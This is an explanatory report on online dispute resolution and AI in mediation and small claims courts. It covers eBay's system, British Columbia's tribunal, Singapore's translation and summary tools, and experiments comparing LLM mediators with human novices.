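# AI in Online Dispute Resolution and Family Mediation

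## How disputes are settled without a trial, and what software does

People in a dispute over a purchase, a tenancy or the end of a marriage usually settle it without a trial. They reach an agreement by themselves or with a mediator, or they let an arbitrator or a small claims court decide. Since the late 1990s, some of this work has moved online. Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute through an online platform, with or without a human third party. Some definitions are wider. The *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) of the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC), a professional body for people who work with separating families, also count phone calls and video meetings as ODR. Courts, arbitration bodies, mediators and legal aid services now use artificial intelligence in these procedures, and many people in a dispute consult a chatbot on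 their own.

### One refund, four procedures

A buyer pays $400 for a new laptop on an online marketplace and receives an older, used one. The buyer asks for a refund, but the seller replies that the listing described the laptop correctly.

In a negotiation, the buyer and seller deal with each other directly. The seller might offer $150 and let the buyer keep the machine. The buyer can accept, ask for more or stop replying. Neither is bound until both agree, and if the talks end without agreement, they have reached an impasse.

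Mediation brings in a third party who helps the two sides talk but cannot impose a result. The mediator may hear each side alone in a private session, or caucus. There the buyer might explain that a course starts on Monday and that a working laptop matters more than cash, while the seller might admit to having the right model in stock and dreading a bad review. A quick exchange then suits both better than any split of the $400. Integrative potential is the extent to which two parties can both gain by trading issues that they value differently.

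In arbitration, the buyer and seller agree, often through a clause in the terms of sale, to let a private third party decide the outcome. The arbitrator looks at the listing, the photographs and the messages and issues a decision, called an award. The award is binding, so if it gives the buyer $400, the seller owes that money.

A small claims court does not need the seller's agreement. The buyer files a claim, and a judge or tribunal member decides it under simplified rules. The parties are usually self-represented, meaning they have no lawyer. In British Columbia, HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) reported a filing fee of 125 Canadian dollars, with another 100 if the case needed a decision and a waiver for people on low incomes. The median small claim took 57 days. For a $400 laptop, the two fees come to more than half the sum in dispute. eBay faced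 the same problem when it considered charging users. Colin Rule, who became its first full-time employee for dispute resolution in 2003, wrote in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017) that it is hard to persuade anyone to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute.

### What a mediator owes the parties

A mediator cannot order the parties to do anything but still has influence, because people confide in a mediator and give weight to a neutral person's hints. Professional codes therefore regulate mediators' conduct. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), a code from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, states the main duties clearly but has the force of law only where a court or regulator adopts it.

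Neutrality, which the code calls impartiality, means "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator may not favor a seller who brings in a new case every week, and one who cannot stay impartial must withdraw. Confidentiality covers everything the mediator learns. Under a stricter rule for private sessions, the mediator may not directly or indirectly convey what a person disclosed there without that person's consent. A mediator can easily reveal a seller's limit indirectly, for example by proposing exactly the refund that the seller privately named as the limit.

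The third duty is to protect self-determination, the principle that the parties decide the outcome themselves, freely and with adequate information. The code forbids mediators from undermining it to raise settlement rates. This matters for software too, because the settlement rate is the easiest result for a platform to measure and advertise.

Mediators disagree about how much they may say on the merits of a case. In the 1990s the law professor Leonard Riskin drew up a grid of mediator styles that contrasted facilitative with evaluative mediation. A facilitative mediator only helps the parties talk, and might ask the seller what a judge would make of the photographs. An evaluative mediator also assesses the case or proposes terms, and might tell the seller that a court would probably order a refund and that $350 would be a sensible offer. *Mapping Mediation* (1998) objected that a neutral's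 evaluation should not be called mediation, but granted that mixed procedures can be useful. In *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, published by Wolters Kluwer, John Lande called both labels misleading and noted that many mediators and trainers still use them even though Riskin himself criticised the scheme. The distinction is still useful for software because a system that produces a settlement figure is evaluative, whatever its maker calls it.

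### Why family mediation is different

A buyer and seller will probably never deal with each other again. Rule found that most eBay users had no interest in building a relationship and wanted a fair result as quickly as possible. Separating parents, however, may have to make decisions together for many years. The AFCC standards therefore ask mediators to encourage discussion of a parenting plan and how to revise it as the child grows. The plan sets out the child's time with each parent and who makes which decisions.

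The child has the most at stake but is not a party. Under the standards, the mediator must tell the parents how a child can give a view, and should make clear that the child does not decide. Consulting the child requires thought about the child's age, pressure from a parent and the emotional risk. Where the law requires it, a court must also approve the parents' agreement.

Domestic abuse alters the procedure more than anything else. A person who fears the other parent may sign whatever ends the session, and the signature will look voluntary. The mediator must therefore screen each person for abuse separately and confidentially before asking for consent to mediate, and must keep watching for it throughout. AFCC's definition covers not only physical force but also control of money and coercive control, a pattern of intimidation, isolation or intrusion that subordinates another person's will.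 Sometimes it is enough to hold sessions remotely or to use shuttle mediation, in which the mediator goes back and forth between people who do not meet. If no safeguard works, the mediator should help the parties find another procedure. The mediator should also consider stopping if the parties are about to sign something the mediator reasonably believes is unsafe or grossly unfair.

None of this fits easily into a tool that computes a compromise from two sets of preferences, and those preferences may themselves come from fear.

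### From eBay to the courts

ODR on a significant scale began with online auctions. In March 1999 eBay linked its site to an experimental dispute service run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts. Katsh recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that about 200 disputes arrived in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. The pilot grew into SquareTrade, a company whose human mediators resolved several million eBay disputes over the next eight years, mostly about the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other. Because it was an outside firm, SquareTrade could not handle many other kinds of complaint, and in 2003 eBay began to build its own system.

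That system eventually faced more than 60 million disputes a year, although only about 1% of purchases went wrong. A staff of 1,000 mediators would have had 60,000 cases each, so Rule and his colleagues wrote software to handle most disputes and left the exceptions to people. The laptop buyer would first choose "not as described" and answer fixed questions about whether the item was broken or counterfeit and how large the difference was. The buyer and seller would then negotiate directly. eBay's data showed that an angry first message usually soured the exchange, so the software wrote the opening message from the buyer's selections instead of offering a free text box. The seller, who had more reason to be polite, wrote the first free-text message. Either side could end the negotiation at any time, and eBay and its payment company, PayPal, would then decide the case.

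The last step was deliberate, because a seller who already has the money gains nothing by agreeing to a refund, and a purely facilitative system would have left the hardest cases open. eBay also tried to prevent disputes. When it made sellers' return terms more detailed and more visible in the listing, return disputes fell by almost 30% in a quarter. These figures come from eBay's internal data, and Rule was describing his own design while running a company that sold ODR software. They are good evidence that the system coped with the volume, but they do not show how often it reached the right result.

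Public bodies took up the idea in the 2010s. In 2016, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) issued its *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, non-binding guidance for disputes over low-value cross-border sales. It describes much the same sequence of negotiation, mediation and a final stage such as arbitration. Rule later worked with courts, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* names him among the first to bring ODR to American state and local justice.

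British Columbia went further and built the Civil Resolution Tribunal around the online procedure. The tribunal opened in 2016 and now takes about 8,800 disputes a year, including small claims under 5,000 Canadian dollars, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). Early on, about 15% of its small claims reached a decision-maker, so The Legal Education Foundation inferred that up to 85% ended in negotiation or mediation. That 85% may include cases that were never negotiated or mediated, because the tribunal also makes default decisions when the other side fails to respond. By March 2026 it had closed 50,332 disputes of all types, including 22,687 that ended in withdrawal or consent, 11,957 that ended in a final decision by a member, and 11,357 that ended in a default decision.

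The European Union's consumer ODR platform failed. It let a buyer ask an online trader to accept an approved dispute body, and every online trader had to link to it. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), the site drew two to three million visitors a year, but few of them filed a complaint. Traders answered only 2% of the complaints positively, which left about 200 cases a year across the Union. If those 200 cases were 2% of complaints, there were about 10,000 complaints a year. The EU said it closed the platform because keeping it running did not meet the Union's principles of efficiency and effectiveness. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025, and its legal basis ended on 20 July.

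The comparison with eBay, which could decide a case over the seller's objection, suggests that the European platform struggled because it could only forward a request, and a trader lost little by ignoring it. Its successor is even more limited. Digital Watch's *ADR deadline falls for European Commission digital consumer redress tool* reported that a new directive obliged the European Commission to provide an interactive information tool by 20 April 2026, with lists of dispute bodies and links to consumer rights.

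### Fixed rules and language models

eBay's early software was rule-based. Programmers wrote every question, every permitted answer and every consequence in advance. Other early tools used more mathematics: Family Winner, a program for separating couples, drew on game theory and decision theory to look for trades, as Vertin, in *AI in Mediation*, explains. Tools like these need their input in a set form. A buyer whose problem matches none of the boxes is stuck. In return, the same answers normally lead to the same result, and when the result is wrong someone can find the faulty rule and correct it.

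A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that replies in ordinary language. Rule (2026), in *AI and Online Dispute Resolution*, describes it as a large neural network that predicts the next word using patterns learned from billions of pieces of text. It builds its reply piece by piece from these predictions, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. The laptop buyer can now type "they sent me some old junk and nobody answers", and the model can turn that into a clear claim (item not as described, seller unresponsive, refund sought) without a programmer having to foresee the wording.

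The drawbacks of this flexibility are that there is no list of rules to inspect and the answer can shift with the wording of the question. The model can also invent a court case in fluent prose, a risk that Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* illustrates with lawyers whose chatbots made up citations. Many products combine the two approaches. Adri, an AI mediator from the American company Dyspute.ai, works through a fixed set of required questions but adapts their wording to each dispute, as the legal technology site LawNext reported in January 2026.

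### The four jobs

AI now does four jobs in this field, and they differ most in who has the last word.

| Job | In the laptop dispute | Who keeps the power to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the parties | Explains the buyer's rights, the forms and the deadlines | Each party, about their own next step |
| Run the talks | Questions both sides, summarises their accounts, passes on offers | The two parties together |
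| Suggest terms | Proposes a $300 refund, with the buyer keeping the old machine | The two parties together, unless they have agreed in advance to be bound |
| Draft a decision | Writes a proposed award or judgment with reasons | The arbitrator, judge or tribunal member who signs it |

Software that informs people can lead them to give up a good claim, even though informing looks like the most harmless of its functions. The British Columbia tribunal's free online guide, the Solution Explorer, had 334,702 sessions by March 2026, compared with 59,740 applications. Some users must have solved their problem, and others were only curious or came back several times, but some presumably concluded that they had no case. If wrong information led them to that conclusion, no judge will ever see the mistake.

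Adri does the second and third jobs. It interviews each side in a chat, lets both correct its summaries before it exchanges them, and then makes the first proposal. Each party accepts or rejects each proposal, with up to 15 proposals over seven days. eBay removed the text box to keep tempers down, but Adri lets people type in anger and offers to remove the hostility from a direct offer before sending it. The parties can refuse every proposal, so formally they decide, but the software's first proposal gives both sides a figure to react to.

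Parties can also hand the decision to software without realizing how much control they have given up. The Program on Negotiation recounts a dispute over a broken lease in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree that it would bind them if they reached an impasse. They resumed negotiating and settled at $270,000, close to ChatGPT's figure of $275,000. One case cannot show that the figure was fair, and the parties seem to have moved because they did not want a chatbot to settle the matter. If they had failed to agree, the figure would have worked like an arbitration award, even though neither side had addressed ChatGPT or received reasons from it.

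Procedural justice, the fairness of how a result is reached, matters most in the fourth job because the parties have no veto. The American Arbitration Association has already launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. Where a human signs the decision, that person keeps the power to decide only if he or she reads the case closely enough to reject the draft. Parties may not be able to tell from a form whether anyone has read their case, as eBay's process for unpaid items shows. A buyer penalized for not paying could appeal by explaining in writing why the penalty was a mistake. The software granted every first appeal automatically, and only a second appeal reached a person. According to Rule, 98% of appeals were first appeals, and the buyers did not know that nobody had read them.

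## AI in small claims courts and tribunals

If the laptop buyer lived in Singapore, the complaint could go to the Small Claims Tribunals. A language model there translates documents for the parties and summarises the case for them and the magistrate. The tribunals take claims of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, or 30,000 if both sides consent in writing.

Sundaresh Menon, the country's chief justice, described the procedure in *The Small Claims Tribunals and the Delivery of Justice* (2025), a speech for the tribunals' fortieth anniversary. An individual pays 10 dollars to file a claim of up to 5,000 dollars. The parties present their own cases because lawyers may not represent them. The tribunal does much of the work that lawyers do elsewhere, identifying the issues, making sure the relevant evidence comes out, and trying to bring the parties to a settlement before deciding the case.

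The tribunals' online platform, which is older than the language model, has let parties file, make payments, and negotiate or mediate online since 2017. Before filing, a claimant answers simple questions, such as whether the tribunals can hear this type of claim and whether the claimant has the documents to support it.

The tribunals added AI partly because their caseload was growing. They received 9,113 cases in 2022 and 11,771 in 2024, a rise of 29% (Lum, 2025, *Small Claims Tribunals roll out AI-powered translation service for users*). Case files have grown too. Menon observed that even simple disputes now come with large amounts of electronic evidence, and expected AI summaries to be part of the solution but probably not all of it.

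### What the Singapore tools do

In August 2023, Singapore's courts signed an agreement with Harvey, an American legal AI company, to explore using generative AI for small claims. The first tool appeared 16 months later. The dates below come from two Singapore Judiciary releases, *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* and the later *Accessible justice in action*.

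| Since | Who can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Parties | Translates the claim form and the notice of consultation into Chinese, Malay or Tamil |
| March 2025 | Parties | Translates the other documents in the case, such as witness statements and emails |
| 10 September 2025 | Tribunal magistrates and assistant registrars | Summarises the case before a hearing |
| 2 December 2025 | Self-represented parties | Summarises the case to help them prepare |

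A party gets the first kind of translation by scanning a QR code printed on the notice. This matters most to a respondent who cannot read the English and might otherwise put the notice aside. The later kind works inside the online platform and translates the other side's filings.

A buyer who is more comfortable in Tamil can use the service to read the seller's statement in Tamil, but must still answer it in English because, as Lum noted, Singapore's courts require documents in English. A mistranslation may also lead the buyer to answer the wrong point. If the service translates "refurbished" as "used", the buyer may prepare to contest something the seller never wrote, and the magistrate, who reads the English statement, would see no sign of the error.

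In *Designing Digital Justice*, Aidan Xu (2026), the High Court judge in charge of innovation, distinguished between written and spoken language. Xu argued that machine translation is good enough for many purposes, but that witnesses will probably need human interpreters for years because their testimony carries emotion and ambiguity. This distinction is hard to apply to much of the evidence in small claims, such as WhatsApp messages, which are written but which people type much as they talk.

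The summary tool uses the case documents to set out each side's position, the evidence each relies on, and the factual and legal issues between them. The courts designed it to give factual summaries without legal advice on the particular case, so the summary the buyer receives should not assess the strength of the claim.

Official accounts differ slightly on what a party sees. The September 2025 release describes summaries of both sides' cases. Xu said the summaries were a way for parties to understand the other side's material, adding "we assume they know what their own materials say". Xu also mentioned "similar" summaries for judges, but it is unclear whether the magistrate and the parties read the same text. If they do not, a buyer could prepare for a hearing without seeing the magistrate's summary of the complaint.

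### How a bad summary could change the result

Suppose the laptop seller has been through the tribunals before and files 40 well-organized pages containing the listing, the terms of sale and a long message thread. The buyer files three photographs and an angry paragraph. In one of the messages, the seller wrote that the warehouse may have sent old stock. A summary could be accurate in every sentence but omit that message, which is the best evidence in the case.

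The summaries might do damage well before the hearing. The buyer reads a crisp summary of the seller's case, decides it looks unbeatable and accepts $50 to drop the claim. The courts hope the summaries will help parties settle amicably, and often they may. But once the buyer drops the claim, no magistrate examines its merits, and the buyer has no reason to suspect that anything is missing from the summary.

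The list of issues is the most delicate part of a summary used at the hearing. In a dispute over a laptop, for example, the summary might give the issue as whether the listing described the laptop correctly. The seller would win on that question because the listing was accurate, but the buyer's actual complaint is that the laptop delivered was not the one listed. In an ordinary court, the buyer's lawyer would quickly object to the wrong question. In the Small Claims Tribunals, the magistrate has to identify the right question, and may be influenced by the summary they have just read.

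The length and polish of each party's submission could also affect the result. If one party files 40 pages and the other files one angry paragraph, a model summarising both has far more material from the first party and may reproduce that imbalance in a neutral tone. It could also help the weaker party by turning the angry paragraph into a clear claim. The courts could find out which happens more often by comparing summaries with the files behind them.

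The judiciary's main answer to such worries is that people will catch the mistakes. Tan Ken Hwee, its chief transformation and innovation officer, made this argument about a different kind of case in a July 2025 interview reproduced in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Singapore* (2026). He said that in a case with 850 volumes of documents, he would find even an 85% accurate timeline instructive, because the parties in an adversarial system can challenge or correct the rest.

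Some of this applies to small claims. The files are far smaller, the parties lived through the events, and the magistrate can question both of them. If a summary gives the wrong delivery date, someone will probably correct it within minutes. Omissions are harder to catch because someone has to notice what is missing, and no lawyer has checked the file for gaps. Menon also stressed that the tribunals depart from the adversarial model on which Tan's argument rests.

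A simple safeguard would be to show each party the magistrate's summary of that party's case and ask what is wrong or missing. Adri, the commercial mediator described earlier, already lets people correct its summaries before the other side sees them. No such step appears in either Singapore release.

Some parties will struggle to use the tools. Menon warned of a digital divide, and Lum reported one human remedy, an agreement signed in April 2025 that allows officers of the Consumers Association of Singapore to represent vulnerable consumers at hearings.

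### How well the tools work

According to the September 2025 release, the courts have tested the summary tool "extensively". Xu said considerable effort had gone into making the summaries accurate and faithful, both in the instructions to the model and in its responses. Neither gave an error rate, a sample size or a description of the test. The releases also do not report how many people have used either tool, and the tribunals' caseload of more than 10,000 a year shows only how many cases the tools could reach. The Star's *Truth decay, echo chambers a challenge for Singapore courts* (2026) said translation and summaries had proven useful to tribunal users, but did not explain how this was established.

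An error rate would also need to be reported with the model tested and the date. Singapore Law Watch's *Legal AI start up Harvey opens Singapore office* reports that Harvey's platform runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies replace their models every few months. A newer model will usually summarise better but may fail in new places, so a court that tested one version in 2025 would have to repeat the test after each change.

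Xu said that Singapore's judges can also use general AI models provided by the government, and that their main complaint has been that these models take in too little text for the amount a court has to read. The remark did not concern the Harvey tool, but it suggests testing that tool for omissions by checking whether a message on page 38 is as likely to reach the summary as one on page 2.

### What Singapore has held back

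The courts have been more cautious with chatbots. They tried several for answering the public's questions about procedure, but were not confident enough in the output to continue. Xu was mainly concerned that chatbots would oversimplify, especially where two rules look alike or the wording is ambiguous. *Navigating AI in the Courts* uses an appeal deadline as an example. The paper is an account by the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a Canadian university group, of a webinar with court representatives from Singapore, South Korea and Australia. If a chatbot gives a deadline of 30 days when the law allows 14, the user may lose the right to appeal. Singapore has preferred decision trees for such questions because users can follow the steps to an answer.

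One argument for letting a model summarize evidence but not state deadlines is that people can check a summary against the original documents, while a self-represented party who asks about a deadline usually has nothing to compare the answer with. This argument applies only to people who open the documents, and the summary is partly meant to save them from having to do so.

Plans to use AI for prediction have also shrunk. In April 2025, Menon thought AI tools might in time help people present their cases and "possibly" assess their chances of success. By May 2026, The Star reported, the judiciary was not considering AI for predictions or decisions, though it was cautiously evaluating AI help with presenting arguments. Predictions can mislead even when they are well calibrated. A buyer with a 60% chance of winning $400 still does not know whether to accept $200 today, since that depends on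 how much time a hearing would take and how badly the buyer needs the money.

Xu described an experiment in which a system, "perhaps using rules rather than AI", would make an initial decision that the parties could accept or challenge, or they could ask for a full hearing before a judge. Xu thought this suitable where clear criteria, such as financial information, settle most cases and there are many precedents, and compared it to the way online shops handle complaints. A rule-based system is easier to inspect than a language model, but people may still accept a wrong decision because it came from a court and contesting it looks like work. The number of challenges would therefore be a poor measure of the system's accuracy. It would be better for judges to re-decide a random sample of the decisions that both sides accepted.

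### India, China and South Korea

India has used translation software on a much larger scale. In a speech to Indian judges published by the Singapore Judiciary, the speaker credited SUVAS, the Indian courts' translation system, with translating more than 31,000 Supreme Court judgments into 18 Indian languages. This use differs from Singapore's because a judgment is already finished when the software translates it. A mistake may mislead readers but cannot change the result of that case, whereas a mistranslated witness statement can. The speaker also cited more than 39.7 million virtual hearings in India, but video hearings do not require AI, so the two figures should not be combined as a measure of AI use in the courts.

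In China, judges regularly use AI for legal research, drafting and checking whether decisions are consistent, as part of a centralised "smart court" system. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reported that these tools significantly reduce workloads, while the courts maintain that AI supports judges and does not replace them. The Laboratory gave no figures for the reduction, and the webinar it summarised had no Chinese speaker. Its account is enough to establish that the tools are widely used, but it contains little about small claims or about whether judges decide differently when they start from an AI draft.

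South Korea's courts launched a new electronic litigation system in January 2025. Among the tools still in development, the Laboratory listed an assistant that would offer people without lawyers templates, guidance and early settlement suggestions. The court's software would then suggest ways to end a case as well as explain it. A party may well take such a suggestion as a hint of what the judge will do, even if the judge has never seen it.

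### The Los Angeles plan

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, serves almost 10 million people. On 6 April 2026 it announced, through Stanford Law School, a project with the school and the company ODR.com to design, build and test an online system for resolving cases. The project is still at the design stage. A year earlier, as part of a wider study of access to the court, the Stanford team had recommended redesigning the court's existing ODR system.

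The project's stated aim is an online pathway for all court users, especially those without lawyers. The announcement does not specify the types of case, such as debt or family disputes, or give a launch date. It does not mention AI either; the closest reference is a remark by Margaret Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, about balancing "advanced technology" with a human touch. The project may well eventually use language models, since most new ODR products do, but so far it is a plan for a better online procedure.

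ODR.com is a subsidiary of the American Arbitration Association, and its president, Colin Rule, built eBay's dispute system. The court is therefore buying from an experienced company whose parent earns income from private dispute resolution and has its own AI arbitrator. These interests don't justify rejecting the partnership, but they make its terms important, especially who may use the data from court cases and whether the system may steer people towards a paid private service.

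Stanford will help design the system and evaluate it. Close involvement lets researchers fix problems early and decide in advance what to record, which most court technology projects neglect. However, the people evaluating the system will also have recommended it and helped to design it. Either publishing its evaluation measures before launch or giving outside researchers the data would remove most of that problem.

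The choice of measures will matter as much as who applies them. If the settlement rate in debt cases rises after launch, it could mean that borrowers found payment plans they could keep to, or that they agreed to pay sums a court would have refused to award. To tell which, the evaluators would need to know the amounts agreed, whether people paid, and what happened in similar cases that went to a judge. Ideally the court would introduce the system at some courthouses before others, as its 36 courthouses are enough for a fair comparison.

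### Counting outcomes

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal publishes the outcomes of its cases. Its Solution Explorer uses set questions to direct people to information that humans wrote in advance, so those outcomes show what an online procedure can do without much AI.

Of the closed disputes counted earlier, about 45% ended in withdrawal or consent, 24% in a member's final decision and 23% in a default for lack of a response. The 45% is the closest figure to a settlement rate, but it is an upper limit because claimants who withdrew may have received the money or may have given up.

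Defaults deserve more attention than they usually get, since they made up almost half of the disputes that ended in a final or default decision. In those cases the respondent gave no account to summarise and took no part in negotiation, so a better summary or a more skilful AI mediator would have changed nothing. Some respondents may stay silent because the claim is plainly right, and others because they didn't understand the notice or were afraid of it.

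The QR code on the notice of consultation, Singapore's oldest and simplest AI tool, is the one that reaches respondents at this point. If it works, fewer respondents should fail to appear, with the largest drop among those who read Chinese, Malay or Tamil more easily than English. The tribunals could check this by comparing attendance before and after December 2024, allowing for the growing caseload.

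The summary tool offers a similar opportunity because magistrates had it for 12 weeks before the parties did. Cases heard in that period can show what happens when only the magistrate reads a summary, and later cases can show what changes when the parties have one too. The public record so far contains only launch dates and assurances, so data on settlement rates, hearing lengths and award sizes from both periods would provide the first measurements of a language model's effects on a small claims court.

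## AI mediators that talk with both sides

An AI mediator is a language model that reads what the buyer and seller write and sends messages to both, whereas Singapore's tool only summarizes a dispute. Real mediation is confidential, so researchers have tested these systems mostly on role-played or invented disputes.

### How an AI mediator takes its turn

Each time a party sends a message, the software reads the exchange so far, scores how much the parties need a mediator, and writes a message if the score is high enough.

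*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes such a mediator, built from two OpenAI models. After each message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini gave a score from 1 to 10. Any score above 7 triggered the larger GPT-5, which wrote to both parties. This saves time because the small model is faster, and the parties wait for the large one only when there is a message to send.

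The instructions listed five reasons to step in: hostile language, deadlock, a misunderstanding, an unreasonable demand, or a request from one of the parties. The model also had to consider how recently it had intervened. In the laptop dispute, "When will you refund me?" might score 3, and "You're a thief and I'll make sure everyone knows" might score 9. After the second message, GPT-5 might acknowledge the buyer's frustration and ask the seller whether the right model is in stock.

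Hale and Gratch chose the threshold of 7 after trying several values on recorded disputes. At 7, the model intervened more in the disputes that ended in impasse. But the score has no fixed meaning, so a newer model may need a different threshold.

### The first comparisons with people

In 2024, researchers were still asking whether a model could write a single sensible message. For *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) invented 50 disputes of four messages each, about subjects such as barking dogs, undelivered orders and a laptop warranty. GPT-4o and human annotators each chose one to three of 13 types of intervention from a Canadian government guide, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. The model and people also wrote messages based on the types that the people had chosen. Evaluators then compared the results without knowing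 which came from the model.

Evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as better than or equal to the human's in 62% of the disputes, and the human's as better than or equal to the model's in 56%, with ties counted in both figures. The model's lead was much clearer in the written messages. Evaluators preferred its message in 60% of disputes and rated it at least equal in 84%.

The humans in this comparison were the researchers. None had trained as a mediator and none was a native English speaker, so the model's fluency may have had a large effect on the evaluations. The evaluators also marked the humans down for assigning blame or proposing very specific solutions. In one dispute, a person refused to take down an embarrassing photo of someone else. The human annotator told the person to delete it, saying it was illegal to keep it online without consent. GPT-4o suggested posting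 a picture that both found funny instead, and the evaluator preferred that message. It is friendlier, but if the law does require deletion, it treats the other person's right to have the photo removed as negotiable.

The test ended after one message, so it could not show whether the preferred message would have led to a settlement. It also did not test the choice of when to step in. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined timing by running GPT on recorded disputes. The model intervened more when frustration was high and in disputes that ended in impasse, and raters judged its messages to be better timed than those of novice human mediators. But these disputes were already over, so the parties could not respond to anything the model wrote.

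### A live test with 164 sellers

Hale and Gratch tested their mediator in ongoing disputes. In their scenario, a buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller refuses a refund, saying the buyer misread the listing, and each posts a bad review of the other. They have four issues to settle: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies.

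The 164 sellers were people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. GPT-4o played every buyer. The human mediators were novices, also from Prolific, but they read the same list of reasons to step in as the AI mediator. Buyer and seller took turns, and after eight messages either could propose a final deal or walk away. If either walked away, the seller and any human mediator lost their bonuses.

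| Mediator | Disputes | Agreements | Walk-aways | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI mediator had the lowest impasse rate, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Gaps at least this large would turn up about half the time even if the type of mediator made no difference (p = .53). The 95% range for the gap between AI and human mediators runs from about 30 percentage points in the AI's favor to 8 points against it. Reliably detecting a true gap of the size in the table would take about 340 disputes in each group.

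The results were clearer for the sellers' tone. GPT-4.1 divided the emotional content of each message into shares that added up to 1. For example, it scored a furious refusal in capital letters as 0.9 anger and 0.1 neutral. The sellers' negative emotion, which combined anger, fear and sadness, averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages.

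Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because mediators step in when tempers are high, and tempers tend to cool. Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, so the AI mediator's messages probably did calm the sellers' language. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-4.1's emotion ratings agreed moderately with human ratings for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

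The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs much more often than the human mediators did. It could write after every message from a party, and it suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it offered the parties two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologize briefly, and the seller would remove or update the review and give 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and both would post neutral updates. One of the human mediators wrote only that both sides would have to compromise.

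Acceptable terms do not always settle a dispute. In one case, a human mediator asked the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and both agreed. They then argued about an apology and the seller's review, the seller wrote an angry farewell, and the buyer walked away.

### How much there is to trade

To measure the integrative potential of each dispute, Hale and Gratch asked each seller to divide 100 points among the four issues according to their importance, and gave the AI buyer a fixed set of priorities. They then applied this formula:

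Integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' priorities

Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists of numbers are in their proportions. It equals 1 if the buyer and seller divide their points identically, and 0 if no issue gets points from both. The formula multiplies the two sides' points on each issue, adds up the results, and divides the total by the "length" of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

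The buyer gave 57 points to the refund, 14 to keeping their own review up, 16 to getting the seller's review removed and 13 to receiving an apology. Suppose a seller cares mainly about reputation and divides the points 10, 70, 10 and 10. Multiplying the two sides' points for each issue gives 570, 980, 160 and 130, which add up to 1,840. Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths of 62.2 and 72.1. Dividing 1,840 by both lengths gives a similarity of 0.41, and subtracting that from 1 gives an integrative potential of about 0.59.

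The sellers in the experiment gave average weights of 38.9, 30.3, 15.7 and 15.1. Their order of priorities was close to the buyer's, with the refund first, and the same calculation gives only about 0.08. But individual sellers varied widely, so many disputes had more potential than this.

The points also show what each side would gain from a particular deal. A partial refund is worth half the refund points, and none of the deals below includes an apology.

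| Deal | Buyer | Reputation-minded seller | Average seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay | 42.5 | 15 | 35.2 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 44.5 | 75 | 49.8 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 73 | 70 | 30.3 |

If the talks with the reputation-minded seller are heading for the first deal, a mediator can suggest the third, in which the seller pays the full refund and gets rid of the damaging review. Both sides then do far better. The average seller would lose about five points by the same move, but that seller and the buyer can still both gain by removing the reviews and leaving the refund partial, because each cares more about the other's review than about their own. Two sides with a score of 0.08 can therefore still have something to trade, since the formula compares priorities as a whole and can miss a useful swap on the smaller issues.

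Hale and Gratch expected a good mediator to make the most difference where integrative potential was high. They added up the buyer's and seller's points, counting a walk-away as zero, and compared disputes mediated by the AI with those mediated by humans. As integrative potential rose, joint points rose more with the AI mediator, but the result was marginal (p = .056, just above the usual .05 threshold). The difference was significant for the sellers' own points (p = .04) but not for the buyers' (p = .16). This is modest evidence that the AI found more joint gains than untrained human mediators did. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it does not show that the AI did better than no mediator at all.

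### An AI opponent and visible priorities

The AI buyer made the experiment easier to control but less like an ordinary dispute. Hale and Gratch took their scenario from an earlier set of role-played disputes, about one in five of which ended in impasse. With the AI buyer and no mediator, more than half did. The researchers used an AI buyer partly to create conflicts that needed a mediator, because many human buyers in the earlier disputes never showed anger. A human buyer might also react differently to GPT-5's proposals than GPT-4o did. If GPT-4o became more agreeable after each proposal, its replies may have calmed the sellers as much as the mediator's words did.

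It matters just as much that the human mediators were novices. Trained mediators routinely look for trades and would probably suggest them far more often than the novices did. The comparison is still useful for small disputes, where the realistic alternative is often an untrained helper or nobody, but it does not show how GPT-5 would compare with an experienced family mediator.

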